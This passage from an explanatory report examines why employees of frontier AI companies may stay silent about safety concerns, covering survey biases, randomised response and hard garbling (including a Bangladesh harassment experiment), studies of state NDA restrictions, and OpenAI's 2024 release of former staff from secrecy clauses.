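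The key takeaways at the top of Mousicos's article don't include the number of respondents or how Movchan found them. How it found them matters more. With just 50 randomly chosen AI workers, an 82% result would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true figure would still very probably be above 70%. But if Movchan found its respondents by advertising a survey about silence over safety, even 5,000 answers could be badly unrepresentative. If it paid members of an online panel who said they worked in AI, many might have been marketing staff at firms that had added a chatbot to their website. Neither group's answers would reveal much about a researcher at Anthropic.

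A publicity firm also benefits when a poll attracts attention, even if the answers aren't representative. It can ask twenty questions and promote the one with the most striking result, or choose wording that makes "yes" easy. That is a reason to see the full questionnaire and the recruitment method before relying on the number, just as it would be if an AI company announced that 82% of its staff were happy with its approach to safety. It isn't evidence that the respondents lied or that Movchan did anything dishonest.

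In the same poll, nearly a quarter of respondents said their company overstated what its AI could do, so most of those who had kept quiet about something didn't make that complaint. But 72% said they would support a pause on AI capability. Either support for a pause is very widespread among people who work in AI, or the poll reached an unusually worried group.

Even taken at face value, the poll's 82% is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among employees in fields like consulting and finance. The two questions differ, but both counted people who had stayed silent even once. The poll is some evidence that people who work on AI hold back in meetings about as often as other employees do. It is weak evidence that they are more frightened, and it can't be used to estimate the concern rate at any frontier company.

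A more useful survey would include separate questions about whether an employee has a serious concern now, what it is about, whether she has told anyone who could act on it, and, last, what stopped her if she hasn't. The first would show what share of employees have a serious concern, and the others would help separate people who complained internally from those who told no one. But a frightened employee might not answer truthfully unless the survey hid her individual answer.

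### People who don't share the worry

Some silent insiders disagree with the critics. The best evidence about AI researchers in general comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers. The team emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random from an online repository of research papers and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry, government or the public sector.

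In the survey, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them.

Many researchers in the survey were worried about fake news or unemployment, so an outsider who is terrified of extinction shouldn't assume that silent researchers secretly agree. Such worries are also often about what other people will do with AI, so a quiet researcher isn't necessarily a suppressed whistleblower. A researcher who mainly fears fraudsters, for example, may have no complaint about her own company.

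The question asked only for each person's greatest worry, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of mass unemployment might reasonably have answered "jobs". The researchers also counted related worries separately. Alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control) accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6%, and humanity's loss of agency or meaning for 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. That is still a minority, but about as large as the group most worried about malicious use.

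In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes that the proportion of researchers naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. This is mildly reassuring, because if fear kept company researchers from naming it, academics should have named it more often. But probably only about 30 of the answers from outside universities named existential risk, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Telling a university survey that AI might end humanity is also much less dangerous for a researcher than telling it that her employer skipped a test, because only the second criticises her employer.

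The survey covered AI researchers in general, and probably few of them were working on the largest models. It also reached only people who had published papers, and frontier companies may not let all their researchers publish. The survey is more than two years old, and since then more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have signed a public call for slower development, so opinion inside those companies may have changed a lot.

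### Who joins and who stays

The researchers in the UCL survey were far more optimistic about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% thought its benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% in a British public survey from 2023. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later.

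In a podcast interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, Wiblin suggested that people who think about a subject all day can end up with very different attitudes from everyone else. He added that most people who build AI systems see them as a way of empowering others, so they are less concerned than the public about a loss of human abilities or relationships. Employees with these views could learn of a plan to automate more work and have no complaint about it.

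A researcher who thinks a company is reckless may not apply, may not be hired, or may leave after a year. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process in the 1980s as attraction, selection and attrition, and argued that it makes the people in an organisation more alike over time.

Modest differences in who applies and who leaves can considerably change the mix of opinions in a workforce. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers think frontier AI companies are moving too fast. Half of these 300 refuse to work for one, the other 700 are all willing, and a company hires everyone who is willing. About 18% of its researchers then think the companies are moving too fast. If a quarter of that group leaves each year, compared with a tenth of the others, and the company hires no one new, the share falls to 11% after three years. Nobody in this example has been threatened, and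 most of the silent employees are content.

Their contentment would be sincere, but it would be weak evidence that the company was behaving well, because the people most likely to object would never have joined or would already have left. An outsider can learn something about what the staff think from their silence in this case, but to find out whether the company is safe, the outsider should also ask researchers who turned down its job offers and those who resigned.

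Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Some people join frontier companies because they think AI is dangerous and want to make it safer. A company that advertises its commitment to safety may attract more such people than a rival that doesn't, and so have more internal critics. No published figures show which effect is stronger at any frontier company, and the balance probably varies between teams.

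### Who doesn't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and they may differ from those who respond. The UCL researchers reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the final analysis included only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Emailing a random selection of authors made the invitation list representative of authors in the collection, but it couldn't correct for differences between the people in the analysis and the rest of those invited.

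A survey with a low response rate may overstate or understate how many employees are worried, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose that 400 of a company's 1,000 employees (40%) have a serious concern and that everyone who responds to a survey is honest. If management runs the survey, worried employees might be wary of it, and only 30% of them might respond, compared with 60% of the others. The survey would then find that 120 of 480 respondents, or 25%, were worried. If a whistleblowers' charity runs it, 10% of the worried employees might respond but only 2% of the others, who see no reason to bother. That survey would find that 40 of 52 respondents, or 77%, were worried.

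Most studies can't measure this bias because they have no data on people who didn't respond. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) was able to estimate it for customers of a consumer goods firm. Only 537 of the firm's 8,880 support conversations, about 6%, ended with a rating, but the firm had transcripts of the rest. The researchers annotated the transcripts, checked the annotations against customers' actual ratings, and then estimated satisfaction for everyone. Customers who didn't respond averaged 2.91, compared with 3.62 for those who did, so the ratings alone would have made customers seem happier than they were.

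The direction could be the same in a company survey, but for a different reason. Dissatisfied employees have more to lose than customers, who can leave without explaining why, and they may worry about what their boss will learn from their answers. An AI company could search its employees' messages in a similar way to estimate what they think, but employees would probably then write less candidly.

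Even a routine survey about teamwork gets limited participation. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) describes a global consulting firm that asks its consultants every week how their projects are going. The response rate in its Central European offices was 60% in 2025. In one sampled month, only about 19% of surveys contained a written comment, although the form asks what the team should do differently. A manager could read hundreds of favourable ratings and learn little about what anyone disliked.

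The consultants had ordinary reasons not to comment, such as being busy or having nothing to add. But some may also have wondered who would read their comments. The firm surveys teams with as few as three members, so a team leader could often guess who wrote a complaint. Tamme and Levin also plan to link survey answers to performance ratings, using a persistent identifier for each consultant. They need the link to test whether listening to employees improves performance, but a consultant who heard about it might tick "agree" without commenting. Their planned experiment will compare human-led surveys with weekly conversations with an AI agent, which may show whether people say more to an AI.

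Recruitment methods can also distort the results. Abdulsalam and colleagues advertised their survey through groups for women, Black people and others underrepresented in AI, and they expected people sensitive to discrimination to be more likely to take part. To attract others, they offered gift cards and ran a prize game at a large AI conference, which they thought might bring in younger people who would skip most of the questions to get the prize. They also asked leaders at Apple, Google and Google DeepMind to encourage their teams to take part. An employee whose manager recommended the survey might wonder which answers the manager wanted.

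Recruitment through affinity groups probably brought in more people who had experienced discrimination, but the survey's wording and layout may have pushed answers in the opposite direction. Every statement described a good workplace, and the most favourable answer always came first, so people who were in a hurry or inclined to agree would have made their employers look better. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

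The employees of frontier AI companies whom outsiders most want to hear from may be the hardest to reach. A researcher who is afraid of her employer can ignore an email from AIWI more easily than she can turn down a reporter she knows. A researcher who no longer expects anything to change may also delete the email, as may one who is content and has nothing to report. Better protection for individual answers could persuade the frightened researcher to reply.

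## Survey methods that protect the person answering

A promise of anonymity protects an employee only if nobody leaks her answer and nobody can guess that it was hers. In a small team, a manager often can guess. If a survey shows that one of seven testers thinks the company released a model too early, and only one of them had argued for a delay, the manager can infer who gave that answer.

Like a regulator's investigation, the company's response to a survey can reveal that somebody complained. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), the economists Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues count this as a leak too, and conclude that leaks are "inevitable even under ideal governance".

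People may hold back a great deal in an ordinary survey. In a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers in Bangladesh, which Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) cite in a later presentation, 20% said they had seen physical harassment at work but only 1% said they had experienced it. Some gap is expected because several people can witness one incident, but a gap this large suggests that many victims denied being harassed.

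### Dice and lists

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which protects people even from the investigator. In one version, each person rolls a die in private. She says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, whatever the truth, and answers honestly otherwise. Nobody who hears a yes can tell whether she said it because of the die. But the investigator knows that about a third of people should say yes because of the die, and can subtract them from the total to estimate what share of the honest answers were yes.

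In a list experiment, employees say how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. Half see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my company hid a test result". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of the staff agree with the sensitive statement.

Both methods need frightened people to follow the instructions. An employee who rolls a 1 is supposed to say yes, a damaging answer that may be untrue, so it is safest for her to say no. If many people do this, a yes is more likely to be a real complaint. Saying yes then becomes more dangerous, so more people say no, until the die no longer protects anyone.

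Chuang, Dupas, Huillery and Seban tested both methods in *Sex, lies, and measurement* (2021), using surveys on sexual and reproductive health. In Cameroon, they set the odds so that half the answers should have been yes whatever people had done, but the highest share of yeses on any of the four questions was 36%. In Côte d'Ivoire, they put each of 12 sensitive statements into two different lists, which should have produced matching estimates. Among women, the estimates disagreed for five of the 12 statements, according to a World Bank blog post about the research, *Sex, Lies, and Measurement*.

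### Hard garbling

Hard garbling gives the die's job to the survey system, so that a frightened person can't ignore the result:

1. The operator chooses a garbling rate, g, and tells everyone what it is.
2. An employee answers yes or no to a sensitive question.
3. If she says yes, the system records a yes.
4. If she says no, the system records a yes with probability g and a no otherwise.

If an employee's recorded yes gets out, she can claim that she said no and the system changed it, and no one can use the record to prove her wrong. A recorded no always means the employee said no, but people are rarely afraid of having given that answer.

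Let r be the share of people who really answer yes and y the share of recorded yeses. The recorded yeses consist of the real ones, r, and the garbled noes, g(1 − r). So y = r + g(1 − r), which rearranges to:

r = (y − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 400 randomly selected employees of a large company take part, g is 20%, and the system records 144 yeses, so y is 36%. Then r = (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 20%. About 80 people said yes, and the other 64 recorded yeses came from people who said no.

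An executive who stole the file could infer a 56% chance that a person with a recorded yes had actually said yes. If only 2% of the staff had said yes, the chance would be 9%. Garbling therefore protects each complainer less when complaints are common, although more colleagues have then made the same complaint.

In laboratory experiments that Chassang and Zehnder report in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024), hard garbling outperformed direct questions. Randomised response did better than their theory predicted. But in a 2019 version of the paper, they doubted that companies could use randomised response regularly, because people who can learn from one another's experience come to behave more as the theory predicts.

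### What the noise costs

The estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 400) divided by 0.8. The true rate is probably between 14% and 26%. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 2 points. A survey with garbling would need 900 people to reach that precision.

The operator can avoid much of this noise by choosing exactly 80 of the 400 people in advance and recording a yes for each of them whatever they say. Boudreau and colleagues call this blocked garbling. It helps most when complaints are rare, because chance variation in the number of garbled answers would otherwise obscure them. The table gives the standard error for 400 people, in percentage points.

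| Method | If 20% say yes | If 2% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Garbling with a separate draw for each person | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Garbling with exactly 80 people chosen in advance | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Blocks can give less protection if the data leak. If an executive knew that the system had chosen exactly one person in a team of five and saw three recorded yeses, he would know that at least two were real. Separate draws avoid this, but Safely Report's *Garbling*, a guide to survey software that offers both methods, warns that they may leave every answer in a small group unchanged. In a team of seven with g at 20%, that would happen about one time in five. An AI company could sensibly use one block for the whole company and publish no team results.

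### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory, with a Bangladeshi garment maker whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers at two plants outside working hours and asked whether their supervisors had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to garbling with g at 20%, and promised everyone confidentiality.

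The interviewers heard each worker's real answer but entered it as a code, and they didn't know whether that worker's code for no would count as a yes. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure, so the researchers discarded her 101 interviews.

| Type of harassment | Control group, asked directly | Estimated increase from garbling | All workers asked directly | All workers under garbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
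| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 8.7% | 13.5% |

The percentage increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because few workers reported either when asked directly. In a control group of roughly 400 people, 1.5% is about six. Garbling raised all three rates by 4 to 5 percentage points. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.5 points in the 2023 paper and about 2 points in the 2024 presentation. Even with the larger errors, the increases are unlikely to be due to chance, but the true increase for physical harassment could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports that garbling also significantly raised reports in two later surveys.

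The researchers tried two other ways to encourage honesty. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, and some left out the questions that identified a worker's team and supervisor. Neither change clearly raised reporting. Chatting may have made women more willing to report sexual harassment and men less willing, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but these differences could be due to chance. Leaving out the team questions may have slightly raised reports of physical harassment. The company had supplied the phone numbers, so workers may have assumed it could identify them anyway.

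### The fear behind a "no"

Random assignment makes it likely that both groups had experienced similar amounts of harassment. If workers answered honestly under garbling, about two-thirds of those who would report physical harassment under it would have said no when asked directly. The share was about a third for threats, which workers were more willing to report.

The extra yeses under garbling are better evidence of fear than of futility or loyalty, because garbling doesn't make a complaint more likely to achieve anything or make a worker less loyal to her supervisor. But workers may have feared gossip and shame as well as retaliation, since being able to deny having complained protects them from all three.

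Even under garbling, about 94% of workers said that their supervisor had not physically harassed them. Some of them may still have been too afraid to say yes, but the experiment didn't show that most workers were hiding harassment out of fear. An outsider who believed the direct answers would have badly underestimated the number of victims but been right about most workers.

The victims were also spread across many teams. The researchers estimate that about 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment under garbling. In those teams, the chance that a second worker reported it was only 8%. A company that waited for two accusers before acting would have missed most of the cases.

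### Could the extra reports be false?

Garbling also protects workers who make false complaints, because they can safely deny having made them. Someone who wanted a supervisor's job might make a false complaint to damage him. If this explained the increase in complaints, the increase should have been larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, the informal requirement for becoming a supervisor, but Boudreau and colleagues found no consistent difference. Chassang and Zehnder did see false accusations in the laboratory, which caused a small but persistent bias.

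Confusion about the system could also explain the higher rates, since the workers averaged less than seven years of schooling. Before the harassment questions, interviewers asked everyone in the garbling group two questions about how the system worked, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted every harassment answer from that 8.8% as a "no", garbling still raised the three rates by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

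It is harder to tell whether workers were responding to the garbling or to the way interviewers described it. The garbling group heard "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and the direct group did not. To check this, interviewers asked both groups directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbling group was no more likely to say yes, which suggests that the script hadn't simply made them more trusting. But complaining about leave takes less courage than complaining about sexual harassment, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out that the wording had an effect.

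Boudreau and her colleagues have designed a larger trial, with 5,377 workers, to settle this. It compares direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, and gives every group assurances that are as similar as possible. If 5% of workers say yes, 84% of recorded yeses are real at the lower rate but only 21% at the higher one. Workers who understand the odds and care about them should therefore report more at 20%. If they don't report more, any deniability may be enough for them, or they may be responding to the reassuring script. The researchers also ask whether an accident has killed anyone at the factory. They can check the answers against newspaper reports to see whether garbling leads workers to say yes falsely. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau 2026) listed no results when it was last updated in January 2026.

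### From garment workers to AI engineers

An engineer at an AI company would easily understand the formula, but she would also think of more ways the protection could fail. For example, the website might log her original answer. Even if the operator published the software, she couldn't be sure the server was running it.

Garbling might also make less difference to her answers. Admitting doubts about safety is probably less shameful than saying a supervisor harassed you. In Bangladesh, garbling raised reports of threats by a much smaller percentage than reports of physical or sexual harassment, because more workers already reported threats when asked directly. If AI employees are fairly willing to tell a researcher about their doubts, garbling would uncover fewer doubts that direct questions miss.

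False answers could be a bigger problem at an AI company than in the Bangladeshi survey. The interviewers there listed specific acts, such as slapping, whereas a "serious concern" is a matter of judgement. An employee who wants the whole industry to slow down might falsely say yes to produce an alarming headline, and one with valuable shares might falsely say no to prevent it. Garbling makes a false yes safer to give and does nothing to discourage a false no.

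Some evidence suggests that AI employees value this sort of protection. The July 2026 statement on slowing AI development had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and 267 of them (24%) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted anonymity even for a view that some of the industry's most senior people had publicly endorsed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). However, the anonymous signers may have been avoiding attention from strangers rather than from their employers.

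### A garbled survey at an AI company

The survey would need an outside operator that employees had reason to trust, such as a university. The company could supply a staff list, which would keep out impostors and let the operator invite a random sample. The operator should garble each answer as it arrives and never store the original.

The survey should also use a question fixed in advance. The question "Do you have a serious concern about how this company handles the risks of its AI models?" would measure the concern rate directly. If the company could change the wording each year, it could keep looking for the version that produced the fewest yeses.

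Repeating the survey can also reveal who has a concern. If g is 20% and the draws are fresh each time, an employee who always says no has a 0.16% chance of being recorded as a yes four times in a row, so anyone with four yeses almost certainly has a real concern. To prevent this, the operator would have to avoid linking a person's answers across surveys or garble the same people's answers every time.

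The operator must publish g before collecting any answers. Otherwise the company could make the result look better by changing g afterwards. In the earlier example, 36% recorded yeses meant that 20% of employees had said yes. If the company later claimed that g had been 30%, the same data would seem to show that only about 9% had.

Asking a randomly chosen control group the same question directly would show how much difference the protection made. Both groups should hear the same assurances, so that only the garbling differs. Suppose 8% of 400 employees said yes when asked directly, and the estimate from another 400 under garbling was 20%. The 12-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it would be strong evidence that some employees were hiding a concern. If the two estimates were similar, either few employees were afraid to answer directly or those who were afraid didn't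 trust the garbling.

The survey couldn't show what the concerns were. Many people with a recorded yes would have no complaint to describe, and asking for details only from those who did would expose them. For the same reason, Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment in answer to a direct question whether they had also complained inside the company, but couldn't ask this of workers whose answers were garbled. The method also wouldn't work well for small groups. In a safety team of 20, if each answer were garbled independently, an estimate of 20% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

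The company's response should allow for the uncertainty in this evidence. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the Bangladesh researchers, suggests that a garbled complaint could justify training or a closer review of a manager, but not dismissal without further investigation. An AI company that found a high rate of concern could bring in an outside evaluator to examine its safety testing.

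Garbling also can't correct for people who don't take part. In Bangladesh, 96% of the workers whom the interviewers reached agreed to participate. The rate might be much lower in a survey of AI employees, especially if the company opposed it.

No one appears to have published a survey of this kind from a frontier AI company. AIWI's survey of AI company staff doesn't appear to use garbling. The extra time probably isn't the obstacle, since explaining garbling made the interviews in Bangladesh only about 4% longer.

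## What people say once secrecy clauses are restricted

Garbling protects people only within a single survey. A law that weakens NDAs can make it safer for everyone in a state to talk, and researchers can compare what people said before and after it took effect. Several US states have passed such laws since 2018, after the #MeToo movement revealed that companies had used NDAs to keep victims of sexual harassment quiet. Studies of these laws test whether a penalty was keeping people quiet, though they aren't about AI companies.

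California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's was the broadest, since it covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied even to contracts already signed. The laws in New Jersey and Illinois covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. All three left trade secrets protected.

### Comparing changes in different places

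Comparing complaints before and after a new law could mislead, because #MeToo was making people in every state more willing to complain. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences. Suppose complaints rise from 10 to 16 per 1,000 workers in a state with a new law, and from 10 to 13 in a state without one. Complaints would probably have risen by about 3 anyway, so the researchers attribute the other 3 to the law. The method assumes that, without the law, complaints in both states would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether complaints in the two states were changing by similar amounts before the law.

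Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied the three laws using reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers from one to five stars. The states also passed other workplace laws at about the same time, such as rules on harassment training. If those laws improved workplaces, they would have raised ratings while the NDA laws were lowering them. The researchers therefore also compared industries, since weakening NDAs should matter most where many workers have signed one. The table illustrates this comparison with invented ratings.

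| State and industry | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law, NDAs common | 3.60 | 3.55 | −0.05 |
| No new law, NDAs common | 3.60 | 3.65 | +0.05 |
| New law, hardly any NDAs | 3.40 | 3.55 | +0.15 |
| No new law, hardly any NDAs | 3.40 | 3.45 | +0.05 |

In the industry where NDAs are common, ratings in the state with the new law fell by 0.10 stars relative to ratings elsewhere. In the industry with hardly any NDAs, they rose by 0.10 stars on the same measure, presumably because of the other reforms. If those reforms raised ratings equally in both industries, the NDA law itself lowered ratings by 0.20 stars, and the reforms offset half of that.

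### What changed on Glassdoor

The real ratings followed a similar pattern. In Sockin and colleagues' 2022 draft, ratings in industries where NDAs are common fell by only 0.04 stars compared with the same industries in other states. When the researchers also compared industries with each other, they estimated a fall of 0.16 stars, or 4.7%, for an industry with average NDA use. The published figure is about 6%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works.

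The "cons" section of reviews also became about 8% longer, while the "pros" section stayed the same length. Mentions of harassment rose by 24% but remained rare. In the draft, only about 2% of reviews mentioned harassment or bullying.

Reviewers also became less likely to leave out their job titles. Glassdoor doesn't publish names, but the job title it asks for can be enough for a manager to identify someone. In the draft, 16% of people who gave three stars or fewer left the title out, and the laws cut that share by about 3.6 percentage points, or 23%. The fall was larger in reviews that mentioned harassment. Fear of retaliation explains this well, because a reviewer who had merely become angrier would have had no particular reason to reveal her job. Glassdoor changed its form to make titles harder to leave out just before California's law took effect, but this affected industries with many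 NDAs and those with few similarly.

An NDA could deter even an anonymous review, because employers have brought more than 100 lawsuits to make Glassdoor reveal who wrote a post, and lawyers advise companies to use broad NDAs to discourage bad reviews. Some people may also have been softening their reviews rather than staying silent. Among people who reviewed more than one employer, the laws lowered the same person's ratings by an estimated 11%.

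The effects were strongest in industries with the most NDAs, such as finance and professional services. California and Illinois each showed a clear fall in ratings, but New Jersey, whose law was the narrowest, didn't. Current employees and people at small companies seemed to react a little more than others, though these differences could be due to chance.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The 4.7% figure compares an average industry with a hypothetical one that has no NDAs. This extends the trend well beyond the data, since even in construction, the industry with the fewest NDAs, 41% of workers had one, compared with 70% in professional services. The estimated difference between those two industries is only about 0.08 stars. The researchers also reran the analysis 500 times as if randomly chosen states had passed the laws, and about 5% of these runs produced a fall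 at least as large as the real one.

The draft and the published paper also seem to differ on whose ratings fell. The draft reported more negative reviews for companies with above-average ratings, but in the published paper the drop was concentrated among companies that already had low ones. The published result fits better with the idea that NDAs hide bad workplaces, but the change between versions is a reason not to rely on that detail.

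Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the laws' effects to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked in the three states in the year before each law took effect. An employee can learn from a headline, without reading the statute, that other people's NDAs might be void.

### More complaints or more to complain about?

Glassdoor reviews don't show when the events they describe took place, so misconduct could have increased after the laws. This seems unlikely, because a manager who can no longer silence the people he mistreats has more reason to behave. *The Costs of Hidden Workplace Harassment* (Karimli, 2024) treats the changes in NDA law as having reduced harassment, and uses that reduction to study how harassment affects innovation.

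Other data also suggest that workplaces improved. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares branches of the same company in states with and without laws restricting NDAs, which 13 states adopted between 2018 and 2020. Using injury records and official findings of violations, it concludes that conditions got better where the laws applied. Vacancies there also closed about 2% sooner, less than a day for a typical job advertisement. The draft is early and the injury records come from employers, but those records and employees' complaints have different weaknesses. If complaints rose while conditions improved, people were probably revealing more of what had already happened.

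deHaan and colleagues also describe what happens to the meaning of silence when NDAs are widespread. A job applicant who finds no complaints about a company can't tell whether it treats people well or gags them, so she discounts the lack of bad news. Good employers then gain less from being good. The same would apply to an AI company whose staff really are content. If it uses the same gag clauses as a rival with something to hide, outsiders have no reason to be more reassured by its employees' silence than by the rival's.

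### Reporters and inspectors

Talking to a journalist is riskier than posting a bad review. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, examined whether the laws affected press coverage. They compared 2,293 public companies from 2018 to 2021, according to whether their headquarters were in one of the three states. The average company was the subject of 3.9 articles a quarter, and the laws added an estimated 0.24 articles, or about 6%.

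The kinds of news that increased fit the researchers' explanation. Articles about legal trouble, crime and social responsibility became more common, while financial news, which the laws wouldn't be expected to affect, didn't change. Companies' own press releases didn't increase either. The share of non-financial articles that were negative rose by about one percentage point.

Direct evidence that employees were talking is weaker. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for signs that a reporter had spoken to employees or unnamed sources, such as "people familiar with the matter". The number of such articles rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, about one-sixteenth of the total increase. Reporters often use what an employee tells them without mentioning her, so employees may account for much more of the increase. But the pandemic fell in the middle of the period, and reporters could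 have been drawn to companies based in California, New Jersey and Illinois for some other reason.

The increase in non-financial news came from companies with more employees than the median. Holstead and colleagues suggest that employees of large companies feel safer because a leaker is harder to identify among many people. If so, weakening an NDA would help an AI researcher less when their evidence is a test result that only ten people have seen.

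Complaints to the government also seem to have risen. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found a significant increase in workplace safety inspections that followed a whistleblower's report. Sockin and colleagues estimated in their 2022 draft that sexual harassment complaints to the federal agency that handles them rose by 26%. Men's complaints rose by 33% and women's by 16%, but the increase for women could be due to chance. Women's complaints had already risen in the year before the laws, so #MeToo may have encouraged many women to come forward before the laws took effect.

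### How employers adapted

Employers behaved as if they expected people to talk. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 50,000 young US companies with venture capital funding. After a state weakened NDAs in harassment cases, startups there hired about 8% fewer women, while their hiring of men didn't change. The average startup hired only about one woman a year, so this is roughly one fewer woman hired each year for every 11 startups. The fall was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated companies. Chen and colleagues think these startups saw each woman they hired as a possible source of a public accusation.

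This is an ugly side effect of a law meant to protect women, although the same startups promoted more women and lost more male managers. It shows that a company can avoid criticism without threatening anyone, by not hiring people it expects to complain. An AI company that could no longer silence safety researchers might hire fewer of them.

### Fear that a void clause leaves in place

The state laws weakened contracts and also strengthened protection against retaliation, which can change behaviour even without an NDA law. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied older state rules that forbid employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. These rules substantially reduced injuries.

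Protection against retaliation is a bigger problem for some of the NDA studies than for others. It covers workers whether or not they have signed an NDA, so the comparison between industries on Glassdoor should remove much of its effect. Holstead and colleagues compared companies by state, so the extra articles they found could come from people who had never signed an NDA but now felt less at risk of being fired.

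Losing a job also hurts more when other jobs are scarce. In *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2021), the economists Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper examined how this affects harassment complaints. They couldn't count the victims who kept quiet, so they looked at the strength of the complaints people filed. For example, 50 people with strong evidence and 50 with weak evidence might complain in good times. In a recession, those with weak evidence are the most likely to decide that complaining isn't worth the risk. If 45 people with strong evidence and 30 with weak evidence still complain, 25 people have gone silent and the share of strong cases has risen from 50% to 60%.

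Dahl and Knepper found this pattern in complaints to the federal agency. The share that the agency judged to have merit rose with unemployment. It also rose after North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits, which made being fired more costly without changing anyone's contract. Fewer complaints during a recession may therefore mean that people are more afraid, not that harassment is less common.

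An experienced AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job, so she may have less to fear from unemployment than most of the people in this study. But she needs an employer that will hire someone known for criticising their previous employer. Neither a law on NDAs nor a company's promise not to enforce a clause can guarantee that.

### Unlawful conduct and lawful risks

All the state laws protect people who talk about unlawful conduct, mostly harassment and discrimination. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's 2019 law already applied when the company was banning departing staff from criticizing it for life. Since 2022, California has also barred employers from using severance agreements to hide unlawful conduct. Neither law would clearly have protected a former employee who wanted to call executives careless about risks that no statute covers.

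The studies also average over thousands of employers, including restaurants, hospitals and banks. In the earlier example, 400 of a company's 1,000 insiders have a serious concern, and 5% of those 400 speak. If restricting secrecy clauses raised that share by 24%, the same proportion as the rise in mentions of harassment, it would reach 6.2%. The number of public critics would rise from 20 to about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

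The effect at a frontier AI company could be much larger, because an employee there may have $2 million in shares to lose, far more than most restaurant workers. It could also be smaller, if AI employees stay silent mainly to protect their reputations or keep their influence. The studies make it more credible that gag clauses suppress some true complaints, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an OpenAI or Anthropic employee with a complaint is to voice it.

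### OpenAI's release of former staff

OpenAI's memo of 23 May 2024 went further than any of the state laws in one respect, by freeing most former staff to give their opinions of the company even if it had done nothing unlawful. If the clause had been keeping worried people quiet, some of them should have spoken soon afterwards.

A few former OpenAI employees spoke publicly. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote on X the next day that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. Less than two weeks after the memo, he and four other former employees put their names to the "right to warn" letter. One of them, William Saunders, testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a court to consider their objections to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business.

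Hilton's case is the clearest, because he said why he had signed the exit agreement and then spoke once the threat was gone. The others are harder to interpret. Kokotajlo, who also signed the letter, had refused to sign the exit agreement and was already free to criticise the company, though the memo made his equity safer. Several of the 12 who went to court had left after OpenAI stopped using the clause, so the memo hadn't released them from anything.

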